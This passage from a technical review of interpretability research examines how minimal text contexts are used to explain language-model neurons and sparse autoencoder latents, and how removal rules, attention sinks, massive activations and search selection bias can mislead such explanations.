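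| 17 / 17320 | coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance | activates weakly on "coffee" and "caffeine" | activates on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| 18 / 9463 | coffee and related terms | activates on "coffee" | activates on "coffee" whatever surrounds it |

Latent 7546 shows how a description can pick out the wrong part of a phrase. Wine and coffee often follow "cup of" and "drank", so they turn up in the top examples, but the latent depends on the words before them. In "We drank poison", with "poison" as the pivot, the relevant context is "drank". Ronge and colleagues tried only a handful of phrases, so we don't know whether "sipped" or "a bottle of" would also activate the latent.

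Liu and colleagues could activate one latent only by putting "Despite" before the token. Only a few dozen tokens activate it in that position, such as "soundness", "manageable" and "reassurance", whereas "drank" seems to leave the next word fairly open. These are all favourable words, which suggests that the latent responds to conceding that something is good before criticising it. The scan can't confirm this because it changed only the second word. Replacing "Despite" with "Although" or "Notwithstanding" would help show whether the latent responds to concessions more generally or depends on the word "Despite" itself.

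Some latents respond to similar phrases with different strengths. Another Llama latent activates most strongly on "have" after "would", and less strongly on "could have" and "would be". Whether "could have" counts as a trigger depends on the retention threshold.

### One distant word

Foote and colleagues measured how far back the relevant words lie by removing a passage's earliest tokens step by step and recording the activation at the pivot. They call the resulting curve an activation trajectory. The average trajectory of 100 neurons per layer becomes shallower from early layers to late ones. In early layers, a few tokens before the pivot restore most of the activation, while neurons in later layers need text from much further back.

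The average curves are smooth, but the curve for a single neuron typically jumps when an important token enters the text. Averaging can turn jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose that each neuron's normalised activation is 0 until the text reaches back D tokens from the pivot, and 1 from there on, with a different D for each neuron. With n tokens of context,

average activation = (number of neurons with D ≤ n) / (number of neurons)

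With 100 neurons, a jump in one neuron's activation raises the average by only 0.01. If the jumps happen at many different distances, the average rises gradually even though no single neuron's activation does. A hundred neurons that each gained activation gradually could produce the same curve. The average also doesn't distinguish a neuron that needs sixty words from one that needs a single word sixty tokens back, so "later layers need longer context" describes how far back the needed text extends, not how many words are needed.

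A neuron in layer 4 illustrates the jumps. Its trajectories are identical for the first five tokens, which make up "category: reptiles", and then jump wherever the token "idae" enters the text, at distances that vary between passages. Animal family names end in "idae", as in "Gekkonidae" for geckos. N2G's importance scores for the neuron also peak at this token. The full passages say a lot about reptiles, but the neuron seems to depend on a category label and the last few letters of a family name. Bird and insect families have the same ending, so changing the label and the family separately could test how much the neuron has to do with reptiles.

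### A relation between words

Some neurons respond to how tokens are related, and the particular tokens hardly matter. Foote and colleagues searched N2G's graphs for tokens that appear both as the activating token and as context. They found many neurons that respond to repeated tokens, including one that activates on a wide variety of unrelated tokens when they are part of a repeated sequence of the form "ab…ab".

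A single minimal context for a neuron that responds to repetition would be accurate but unhelpful. One passage might shrink to "red fox … red fox" and another to "Table 4 … Table 4". Neither text alone shows whether the neuron responds to foxes, tables or repetition. Someone would have to compare several shortened texts to see the pattern.

Replacing one word at a time makes the problem worse. If N2G changes the first "red" to "grey", the sequence no longer repeats, so the activation should fall. The same happens with every other word, so each word looks necessary and the neuron looks like a detector for one exact phrase. Changing both copies of "red" to "grey" would keep the repetition and show that the colour didn't matter.

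Foote and colleagues connect this neuron with in-context learning, a model's use of earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Earlier research had found attention heads, called induction heads, that detect a repeated sequence and raise the probability of whatever followed it the first time. The neuron may well use the output of such a head, but we can't tell from its graph.

### Several unrelated triggers

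Another neuron in the same model responds to variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the English phrase "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish phrase "kollegers berättigade". Its graph has three separate parts with no words in common. The long passages contain much that is irrelevant to the neuron, and a reader might look for a theme that links them all. Pruning the passages makes it much easier to see that there may be none.

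Three disconnected parts don't prove that there are three unrelated features. N2G connects texts by exact words, so it would separate "in the" from the Italian "nella" even though they mean the same thing. The graph of a repetition neuron could split in the same way, because "red fox" and "Table 4" share no words. N2G can't determine whether the triggers share a meaning or a relation, so someone has to judge that. A count of triggers is also only a minimum, since a different corpus can reveal others.

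### Evidence spread over a passage

Language, topic and style often show up in many words at once. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, explains how neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small can respond to such properties. Six of that layer's attention heads spread their attention over a wide stretch of text, and depend only weakly on which words are in it. Their combined contribution to a neuron's input is then close to a weighted sum,

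contribution ≈ Σ p_i · c(x_i)

where p_i is the weight on position i, the weights add up to 1, and c(x_i) is a fixed score for the token at that position. The scores come from the model's weights, plus one sample text that sets their scale. On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution, and left about 14% of the variance unexplained.

For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "centre", "Labour", "London" and "BBC", and the lowest-scoring include "favor", "center", "color", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson concludes that the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. Other neurons respond to astronomy texts, religious texts or code, and the method finds hundreds of such neurons. Neuron 704 never activated on the sample text, so its feature can't be an accident of the passage Gibson chose.

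A search for a short trigger goes wrong on a neuron like this, in a way that depends on the removal rule. A simplified version of the neuron gives every token equal weight. In a passage of 500 tokens, 20 British words score 10 each, and all other tokens, including the pivot, score 0. The average is 200 / 500 = 0.4, so a context has to reach half of that, 0.2.

If the search replaces dropped words with neutral blanks, the length stays at 500 and any ten of the 20 British words are enough. Each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten is a minimal context. If the search cuts words out instead, the text gets shorter and each remaining word has more weight in the average. "Favour" and the pivot make a two-token text with an average of 5, more than twelve times the original. Each of the 20 British words is then a minimal context, so the neuron looks like a detector for whichever one the search keeps.

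Neither answer is a good description. The first lists ten arbitrary words, and the second omits that the neuron's activation depends on the whole passage. American words lower the sum, so deleting them can raise the activation. Gibson didn't shorten any texts, and the formula may not hold for a text of two tokens, so how neuron 704 would respond is a guess. The table of scores describes this neuron far better than any short text could.

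Position can cause a similar mistake. Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends almost entirely on a token's position. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these neurons respond to different ranges of positions and together cover the whole length of the input. Suppose a neuron is active only at positions 400 to 600 and the pivot is at 500. The search can cut 100 earlier words without effect, but cutting one more moves the pivot out of that range and switches the neuron off. The search would end with 399 arbitrary words, each apparently necessary. Replacing words with blanks avoids this because the pivot doesn't move. The larger OPT models encode position less precisely, so the problem may be less common in them.

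### Latents that last for many tokens

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token's vector separately, even though a topic may continue for pages. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent a memory and let training decide how long it should last. At token t, latent j has an activation a_j(t), which depends on the current vector, and a state h_j(t), which also includes the past:

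h_j(t) = λ_j · h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) · a_j(t)

The coefficient λ_j sets how quickly the state fades. At 0.5, the effect of an activation halves with every token. At 0.99, the effect takes about 69 tokens to halve, and at 0.999, the highest value allowed, it takes about 693 tokens.

Luo and colleagues tested Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and found that most latents in both models were fast and a small minority were slow. Fast latents often respond to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns, and are relatively more active on nouns. Slow latents are relatively more active on punctuation and conjunctions, and their states follow the subject of the text. In sequences spliced together from exam questions on different subjects, the states of the slowest latents predicted the current subject almost as well as those of latents chosen using subject labels.

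Explanations based on top examples work less well for these slow latents. Luo and colleagues had a language model write an explanation from each latent's strongest contexts and then use it to predict activations on other text. In Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.89 for the faster half of the latents and 0.79 for the slowest 1%. The pivot is a poor guide to what a latent responds to if, for example, it is a comma in a text about chemistry.

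Before pruning a text for a slow latent, a researcher would have to choose whether to measure the latent's activation or its state. The state can be high at a token where the activation is zero, because of much earlier text. The state also depends on how far back the trigger is. If λ_j is 0.99, cutting 200 irrelevant tokens between the trigger and the pivot makes the trigger's contribution about seven times as large, even if nothing else changes. A shortened text could therefore pass the test easily without showing how long the latent normally retains information.

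### Latents for whole passages

Other researchers drop the pivot and give each latent one value for a whole span of text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes an autoencoder that receives the average of the model's vectors over a span of tokens. Averaging tends to cancel out details that vary from token to token, so what remains is more likely to reflect a topic or a type of behaviour.

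In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained similar autoencoders on passages of 32 to 512 tokens, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and checked how many had a consistent meaning that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, couldn't explain. The share was 34.8% for latents trained on passage averages and 17.2% for those from a standard token-level autoencoder, so by this measure most latents of either kind lack a clear high-level meaning.

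Wang and colleagues also tested whether latents could detect backtracking without its usual vocabulary. Backtracking means giving up one approach and trying another. It often comes with words such as "wait", but a passage can express it without them, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". For each autoencoder, they chose one latent that detected backtracking and tested it on passages rewritten to remove the cue words. The latent from the autoencoder trained on passage averages detected 66% of these passages, while the latents from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%.

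One of the token-level autoencoders detected reasoning best overall on the original passages, and its dependence on cue words became clear only after the rewriting. Pruning could also have revealed this dependence if it had reduced a passage about changing plans to the word "wait". For the passage-level latent, however, deletion is much less useful than rewriting. Backtracking is a relation between an earlier plan and a later one, and a writer can express it in many ways that share no words. Deleting words would also shorten the text over which the autoencoder averages, so a short text could again get a high value simply because it contains little else.

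### What a trigger says about the output

A minimal context shows which words are enough to activate a neuron, but not which of their properties matters, as "Despite" and "coff" illustrate. It also doesn't show what the model does with the activation.

An active neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Voita and colleagues compared this direction with every token in the vocabulary to see which next words it favours. The token detector for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". For over 80% of the token detectors in the largest OPT model, the direction points away from the tokens that trigger them. This makes sense because the residual stream should represent the next word by the last layer, and these neurons help remove the word the model has just processed. A researcher who labelled the neuron "weather" from its minimal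 context, and then boosted it to make the model talk about weather, might make the model talk about it less.

Two neurons with the same trigger may also have different effects. Foote and colleagues compared the graphs of all neurons in their model and found 60 pairs that overlap by more than 90% in both activating tokens and context. In one pair the graphs are identical, although the neurons are in layers 1 and 4. The comparison covers only what activates them, so the layer 1 neuron could be supplying information to later layers while the layer 4 neuron affects the prediction more directly.

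Liu and colleagues described what activates each of 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, then raised each latent's activation and described which next tokens became more likely. Both descriptions were reliable for 215 latents, and for 70.7% of those the two did not express the same concept. They were usually still related, as with a latent that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. In 7% of cases there was no clear connection, as with a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

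The exact percentages depend on where one draws the line between the same concept and a related one. A language model did the sorting, and the researchers reviewed some of it. When two people independently sorted 40 latents into the same three groups, they agreed on 70% of them. But "whilst" and progress are different concepts even under a generous definition of "same", and no one could have predicted "whilst" by shortening the input.

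## What happens to a model when words are removed?

Removing a word takes away its meaning, but it also gives the model a text that may be unlike anything in its training data. If a neuron's activation then changes, either could be the cause. The second is called distribution shift, and each way of removing words produces a different kind.

### What each removal rule changes

Removing a word moves every later word one place to the left. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so a cut slightly changes the input at every later token. Many newer models encode only the distances between tokens, so a cut changes only the distances between words on opposite sides of it. In both kinds of model, the cut also creates new neighbours. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes an attention head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. If a search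 deletes everything between an apostrophe and the pivot, this head may respond at the pivot and change the neuron's activation, even if none of the deleted words were needed to activate the neuron.

Replacing a removed word with a mask or padding token keeps the other words in place but adds a new symbol. BERT was trained to fill in masks, but a model trained only to predict the next token may never have received such a symbol in training. Its vector for the symbol could then be close to its random starting values, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports for some rare characters in Llama and Qwen models.

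In an extreme example from Hase and colleagues, a classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and its predictions are then explained by masking. Every explanation depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Masking can also shift predictions in a consistent direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical image classifier that leans towards "healthy" when researchers mask irrelevant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. Researchers could check a neuron for a similar bias by masking words in passages that don't activate it. If it starts to activate, the mask itself may be responsible.

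Hiding a word from attention leaves the other words in their positions and adds no replacement symbol. But the weights that an attention head gives to the visible tokens must add up to one, so the hidden word's share goes to the others. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to the first token, 0.06 to "court" and 0.04 to "guilty". Hiding the first token raises the other two weights to 0.60 and 0.40, so each of those tokens contributes ten times as much as before.

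Attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The apostrophe head does this whenever the previous token isn't an apostrophe. The first token contributes very little to the head's output, so the head is in effect switched off. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured the effect of removing the sink. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book visible, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 visible. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better.

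Hiding words can also create a new attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that a token in the middle of a text immediately became a sink when it could attend only to itself. A search that hides every word before the first one it keeps puts that word under the same restriction.

Replacing the removed words with samples from a language model produces more natural text, but the new words can also affect the neuron's activation. For example, if "fraud" is removed from a text that still contains "guilty", the language model may put it back. Averaging over many samples makes the result depend less on any one replacement, but it measures the neuron's average response to typical texts containing the kept words rather than its response to those words alone.

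### Five rules compared on classifiers

Hase and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on SNLI and on the film reviews in SST-2. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so any difference in accuracy between rules had to come from the rule.

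The two least damaging ways to remove tokens were hiding them from attention and replacing them with the mask token. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than hiding them for RoBERTa, and replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token for BERT. Averaging over sampled replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

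They treat a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the text is further from the training data. That seems fair for most of the rules but doubtful for sampling. Of the five rules, sampling probably produces the most natural text, and accuracy may fall instead because the new words suggest a different label.

Another reason masks worked well is that BERT and RoBERTa both learned to fill them in before being trained to classify. So the result offers little support for Neuron to Graph's use of padding tokens in a model that only predicts the next token.

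### Why the first token is different

Truncation removes everything to the left of some point, and Neuron to Graph's leftward search tests only truncated texts. Texts that begin mid-sentence probably don't confuse a language model, because they are common in training. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, developers usually join documents and cut the result into pieces of equal length. Training also covers short texts. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model's state at the fifth token of a long training sequence is the same as it would be if the text ended there.

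Removing words from the start of a text can cause trouble because many models treat whatever token comes first in a special way. In the middle layers, a few entries of that token's residual stream vector become enormous. Researchers call these entries massive activations, although they aren't the activations of neurons. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) requires the largest to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text.

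Their explanation starts from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. At later positions, attention mixes in vectors from other words. At the first position it applies the same fixed linear transformation in every text, which pushes almost any token towards a common direction. An early feed-forward block greatly amplifies vectors that point that way, and the result stays in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels it. (The details may vary. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one earlier account of the amplification fits only a few models, and that a single entry in the feed-forward block's input controls it.)

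These values matter to a neuron because most models rescale each vector before a layer reads it. For a vector h with d entries and length ‖h‖, the usual rescaling is

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

In an invented example with four-entry vectors, "charges" is (1, 2, −1, 1000) and "banana" is (3, −1, 2, 1000). After rescaling, they are about (0.002, 0.004, −0.002, 2) and (0.006, −0.002, 0.004, 2), so a neuron receives almost the same input for both words. Sun and colleagues found the same in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different first tokens had cosine similarities close to 1 after the amplification.

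Removing words can make an irrelevant word look necessary if it leaves the activating token first in the text. Suppose a neuron activates at "charges" whatever comes before it, but the activation might fall from 4.0 to 0.3 when "charges" is the first token. Neuron to Graph would then put back "fraud", which would seem to matter because the activation would return to 4.0, when the actual reason is that "charges" is no longer first. The tool's next step would reduce the error, because masking "fraud" keeps "charges" in second place and gives "fraud" an importance near 0. A search that only deletes words has no masking step, so it would report whichever word it tried to delete last as necessary.

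### The effect on sparse autoencoders

The extreme values can disrupt latents more than neurons, because the autoencoder has to reproduce these values. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layer along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of latents, and separate training runs produce different combinations. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had no match in a second run.

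The autoencoders allowed 64 active latents per token. At tokens with extreme values, about 63 of the 64 were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction in the three models tested. That leaves very little room for latents that represent the token's meaning. If truncation moves "charges" to the front of the text, a latent that normally responds to that word could drop to zero, even though the latent needs no context.

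Other autoencoders, such as the Qwen Scope set for Qwen models, have the opposite problem because their developers removed such tokens from the training data. Delisle and Tan measured the error of one Qwen Scope autoencoder outside the dominant direction. The error was 178 times the variance there on all tokens, but 0.25 times the variance after they excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest vectors. The test texts were 128 tokens long, so 0.8% is about one token per text, which suggests that most of the excluded tokens were first tokens. If the pivot were the first token, the autoencoder would be processing a vector unlike any in its training data, even if the language model had been trained on similar text.

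Delisle and Tan's fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The fix makes the autoencoder more reproducible but can't restore information about the pivot that the language model has lost.

### Start markers and filler text

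The simplest way to keep the pivot out of the first position is to put something else there. Many models normally receive a special start-of-text marker before every text, and a researcher can keep this marker while shortening the text. The two-token texts that Liu and colleagues used in DAFI already work this way.

Removing the start-of-text marker can make a model's predictions much worse. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* trained small models with and without a marker fixed in the first position. Removing the marker from a model that was always trained with it raised the cross-entropy from 2.69 to 7.56. Adding one to a model trained without the fixed marker made almost no difference.

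Delisle and Tan's measurements show how much the right precaution depends on the model. The table gives the share of variance along the dominant direction for all tokens, then with the first position and any special tokens excluded.

| Model | Start marker | All tokens | Ordinary tokens after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | not used | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | present | 96.6% | 2.9% |
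| Llama 3.1 8B | left out | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | present | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | left out | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | not used | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | not used | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, the effect is almost confined to the first position, so putting any token before the pivot should protect it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the marker confines the effect, but without the marker, the dominant direction also accounts for most of the variance among later tokens. The same happens in Pythia and Qwen in ordinary use, so moving the pivot away from the start may not be enough.

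Many of the later tokens are probably punctuation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found extreme values at the first full stop or line break in Llama-2-7B, and at words such as "and" and "of" in some other models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B they occur at the first full stop rather than the first token, unless the text begins with a start marker, in which case they occur there instead. Deleting a full stop far from the pivot could therefore change the model's internal state in ways unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

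For models without a marker, a researcher can add a filler prefix, a little neutral text such as a line break. Gao and colleagues used a padding token this way to check for absolute position. If the neuron's activation on "charges" is 0.3 alone and 4.0 after a line break, the low value came from the word's position. If it is 0.3 in both cases, the neuron probably needs context. Xiao and colleagues have good evidence that the content of the first tokens hardly matters. When they replaced the first four tokens of the book with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, close to the original 5.40.

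Long fillers made of one repeated token are riskier. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, repeated the start marker eight times before texts of up to 64 tokens. Cross-entropy rose from 2.66 to 2.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.22 to 3.92 in Llama 3.2 1B. Each copy of the marker can attend only to other copies, so the model processes it like another first token. A varied filler avoids this but adds words that could affect the neuron, so it makes sense to try several fillers and check that the activation stays about the same.

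### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues showed that a shortened text can become very strange without changing a classifier's prediction. Their method, input reduction, uses the gradient to estimate each word's importance, removes the least important word, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. To find even shorter texts, they used a beam search that considers up to five of the least important words at each step.

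They tried it on three tasks that each have two inputs, and shortened only one of them. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage, and they shortened the question. In SNLI, they shortened the second of two sentences, called the hypothesis. In VQA, they shortened a question about an image. The shortened inputs averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 for SNLI.

In one SQuAD example, removing words reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, removing words reduced "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and the model's confidence in its original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Across the full datasets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

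Feng and colleagues then gave 200 examples from each task to crowd workers. The table shows the workers' accuracy, averaged over the three labels for SNLI, and the results after the attempted remedy.

| Task | People, full text | People, reduced text | Words left | People, after remedy | Words left, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 2.3 | 51.6 | 5.0 |
| SNLI | 69.3 | 47.0 | 1.5 | 48.9 | 2.2 |
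| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.3 | 51.9 | 2.9 |

Accuracy on these examples was 100% by design, because the experiment used only examples the model had answered correctly and the reduction preserves the answer. People had no clear preference between the reduced texts and texts of the same length with words removed at random.

One SQuAD passage describes where the Panthers and the Broncos each practised before the Super Bowl. The question is about the Broncos, but "Broncos" has the lowest gradient-based importance score, so it is removed first. Nobody could answer the remaining question, "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", yet the model's confidence hardly changes. Importance scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next.

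Feng and colleagues attribute this behavior to overconfidence. Training never teaches the model to be uncertain about fragments, so it keeps giving its original answer. To fix this, they continued training the model on shortened examples and rewarded uncertainty. Accuracy on full texts barely changed, and the shortened version of one question went from "did" to "spend Astor money on?". Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length gave no such improvement. The method worked best on SQuAD. On SNLI, people's accuracy on the shortened texts rose by less than two points.

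### Training on shortened texts

Hase and colleagues instead added shortened texts to the training data. For every training example, they included a copy that kept the original label but only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost vanished. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

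Feng and colleagues' remedy trains the model towards maximum uncertainty on a fragment, whatever the fragment contains. With Hase and colleagues' remedy, the model's prediction depends on how often each label goes with that fragment in the training data. If 60% of the training examples that shrink to a certain fragment have the label "contradiction", the model should learn to give that label a probability of about 0.6.

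Explanation scores were often worse for models that handle shortened texts well, though one might expect them to be better. These are the results for Parallel Local Search (as before, lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better).

| Dataset | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, with shortened texts | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, with shortened texts |
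|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 | 56.31 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 | 39.95 | 26.96 |

Hase and colleagues think the standard models' scores were too good. Unfamiliar input can easily push a model's confidence close to 0 or 1, which gives a search more chances to find a high score.

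Of the two measures, sufficiency is closer to the test for a minimal context, and it became much worse only on SNLI. This is somewhat reassuring for longer texts. But SNLI has by far the shortest texts of the five datasets, and keeping 5% of an SNLI text leaves only a word or two, about as long as many minimal contexts.

Neither remedy is much use to someone studying the neurons of an existing language model, because more training would produce a different model, in which a neuron might no longer respond to the same thing.

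### The model did respond to the short text

A defender of short texts could say that distribution shift doesn't matter, because the neuron's activation on "court charges" is a fact about the neuron. Hase and colleagues accept that it is a fact. Earlier critics had argued that when performance falls on unfamiliar inputs, one can't tell whether lost information or the shift is the cause. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the words changed that model's output, and a model familiar with those inputs would be a different model.

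Their own objection is that readers assume an explanation reflects what a model learned from data, but the model's response to unfamiliar input depends more on its random starting weights and on choices its designers made for other reasons. This is a good point, but random starting weights influence familiar behaviour too. For example, they presumably determine which neuron in a layer ends up responding to trials. However, training corrects the model's errors on ordinary text, while its response to a stray mask may never have affected its training.

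For neurons, it may be clearer to ask about the mechanism. Measuring a neuron's activation on "court charges" shows that it activates on that text. The measurement supports the claim that the neuron activates in trial reports because of the word "court" only if "court" affects the neuron in the same way there as in the short text. Researchers can partly check this because every attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so they can calculate how much each head contributes to the neuron's input in the full passage and in the short text. The short text is probably a good guide if the same heads bring in information from "court" both times, but not if its activation comes mostly from heads that have lost their attention sink.

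Trying several removal rules is easier. If {court} is sufficient whether the other words are cut, masked or hidden, the result is wrong only if three different kinds of distribution shift all produce the same mistake. This could happen, since all three rules leave the model with very little text, but it's much less likely than a mistake under one rule.

### Odd subsets can be real cues

A short text that makes no sense to people may still contain something the model reliably uses. Carter, Jain and colleagues applied backward selection to networks that sort CIFAR-10's small photographs into ten classes (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, 2020). They kept 5% of each image's pixels and blanked out the rest. One network, ResNet20, was 92.5% accurate on both the full images and the remaining pixels. People classified the reduced images correctly 19.2% of the time,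 compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Although this looks like the overconfidence that Feng and colleagues describe, Carter and colleagues tested another explanation by training new networks on only the selected pixels and evaluating them on the selected pixels of new images. Accuracy was again 92.5%, compared with 50.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. They say a network "overinterprets" its input when it relies on such patterns without any feature that people would recognise. In the larger ImageNet dataset, for example, the pixels that were enough for a "pizza" classification came mostly from the plate and the table.

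The retraining result is weaker than it looks because the pattern of kept and blanked pixels could reveal the answer by itself. The original network processed each full test image before the search chose which pixels to keep, and the search chose them to support that network's answer. A new network could learn to read the answer from the pattern. The pattern of randomly chosen pixels doesn't reveal the answer, so the gap between 92.5% and 50.3% may not come entirely from what the kept pixels show.

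The subsets also transferred poorly between networks that had trained on full images. One network was 94.8% accurate on its own 5% subsets, but three others, including a second copy of the same design, were only 26% to 29% accurate on them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that there are many different patterns a network could rely on. Feng and colleagues found much better transfer when they gave 150 reduced SNLI texts to a second model with a different design. It made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance with three possible labels, but this much suggests that both models had learned the same cue. SNLI hypotheses are known to contain such cues, since a model can learn to predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone.

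Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, report that models for tasks such as code search perform about as well when 80% of the input is masked. But they trained the models on masked data, so their results show that the remaining text was informative enough to learn from, and give little evidence of how a model trained on full text would respond to it.

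### How far the classifier results carry over

A classifier has to choose one of its labels, even for "dancing", whereas a neuron can simply stay inactive. Suppose a neuron reaches half its peak on one token in 10,000. A meaningless fragment is then very unlikely to pass the retention test by accident, although it could easily keep one of three labels. This makes the worst results of input reduction less likely for neurons, at least for any single fragment. (A search that tries thousands of fragments has many more chances.)

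Language models have also trained on much more varied text than SNLI classifiers, including headlines, lists, search terms and documents that start in the middle. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-2's developers put a marker before each paragraph and then cut up the text, so the first token in training was mostly random. "Of fraud charges" is probably not unusual for such a model. A sentence with six scattered words missing is much rarer, so truncation with a start marker or filler should cause less distribution shift than deletion in the middle. But Neuron to Graph shows that truncation often keeps words that don't matter.

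A more helpful lesson from overinterpretation is that people's inability to make sense of a minimal context is weak evidence against it. The reptile neuron that Foote and colleagues studied responds after "idae" and a category label. Someone who saw only those fragments might dismiss them as nonsense, but "idae" is a reliable sign of an animal family.

The comparison of removal rules is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on overconfidence or on having labels. BERT lost up to 10 more points of accuracy under one rule than under another, even though the same words were missing. The choice of rule could also determine whether a neuron close to its retention threshold passes or fails.

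## How can a search overfit to its own score?

A search that tries many contexts and keeps the one with the highest activation will usually overestimate how well that context activates the neuron. Each measurement depends on both the kept words and the text around them, so the search often picks a context whose surrounding text happened to raise the activation. This selection bias can occur even if every text is natural and the removal rule is good.

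### Picking the best of 1,000 contexts

A neuron always has the same activation on the same text, so chance plays no part in a claim that one exact text activates it. Chance can affect a claim about the kept words in general. Suppose a search keeps three words from a passage, fills the gaps with ordinary text drawn at random, and measures the activation once. Other filler would have given a different activation.

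In the simplest example, the search tries 1,000 contexts and none of them is any better than the others. Each has an average activation of 1.0 across all surroundings, and single measurements vary normally around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is 2.0, which is two standard deviations above the average. A normal variable exceeds that point about 2.3% of the time, so about 23 contexts pass by chance. The expected best of 1,000 is 3.24 standard deviations above the average:

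1.0 + 3.24 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6

The remedy is a fresh measurement. In new surroundings, the winner's expected activation is 1.0, the same as for the other 999 contexts. If the researcher retests all 23 contexts that passed, there is a 59% chance that none of them passes again. (Running the winning text a second time is no use, because it will give 2.6 again.)

The bias grows with the amount of searching:

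| Contexts tried | Expected number above 2.0 | Expected best score | Expected score of the winner in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 228 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 2,275 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

EPO, one of the replacement searches, tests 76,800 variants for one neuron. That count would put it near the bottom of the table, but many of the variants are near-copies of each other, so they provide fewer independent chances of a high score by luck than 76,800 unrelated contexts would. EPO also accurately reports the activation of a whole text. The bias appears if a reader attributes that activation to two or three words in the text.

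Real contexts differ in their true averages, so only part of the winner's lead comes from chance. If these averages also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected best score among 1,000 contexts is about 3.3, but the winning context averages only about 2.15 in new surroundings. The search has found a good context, but the score overstates that context's average by more than 1.

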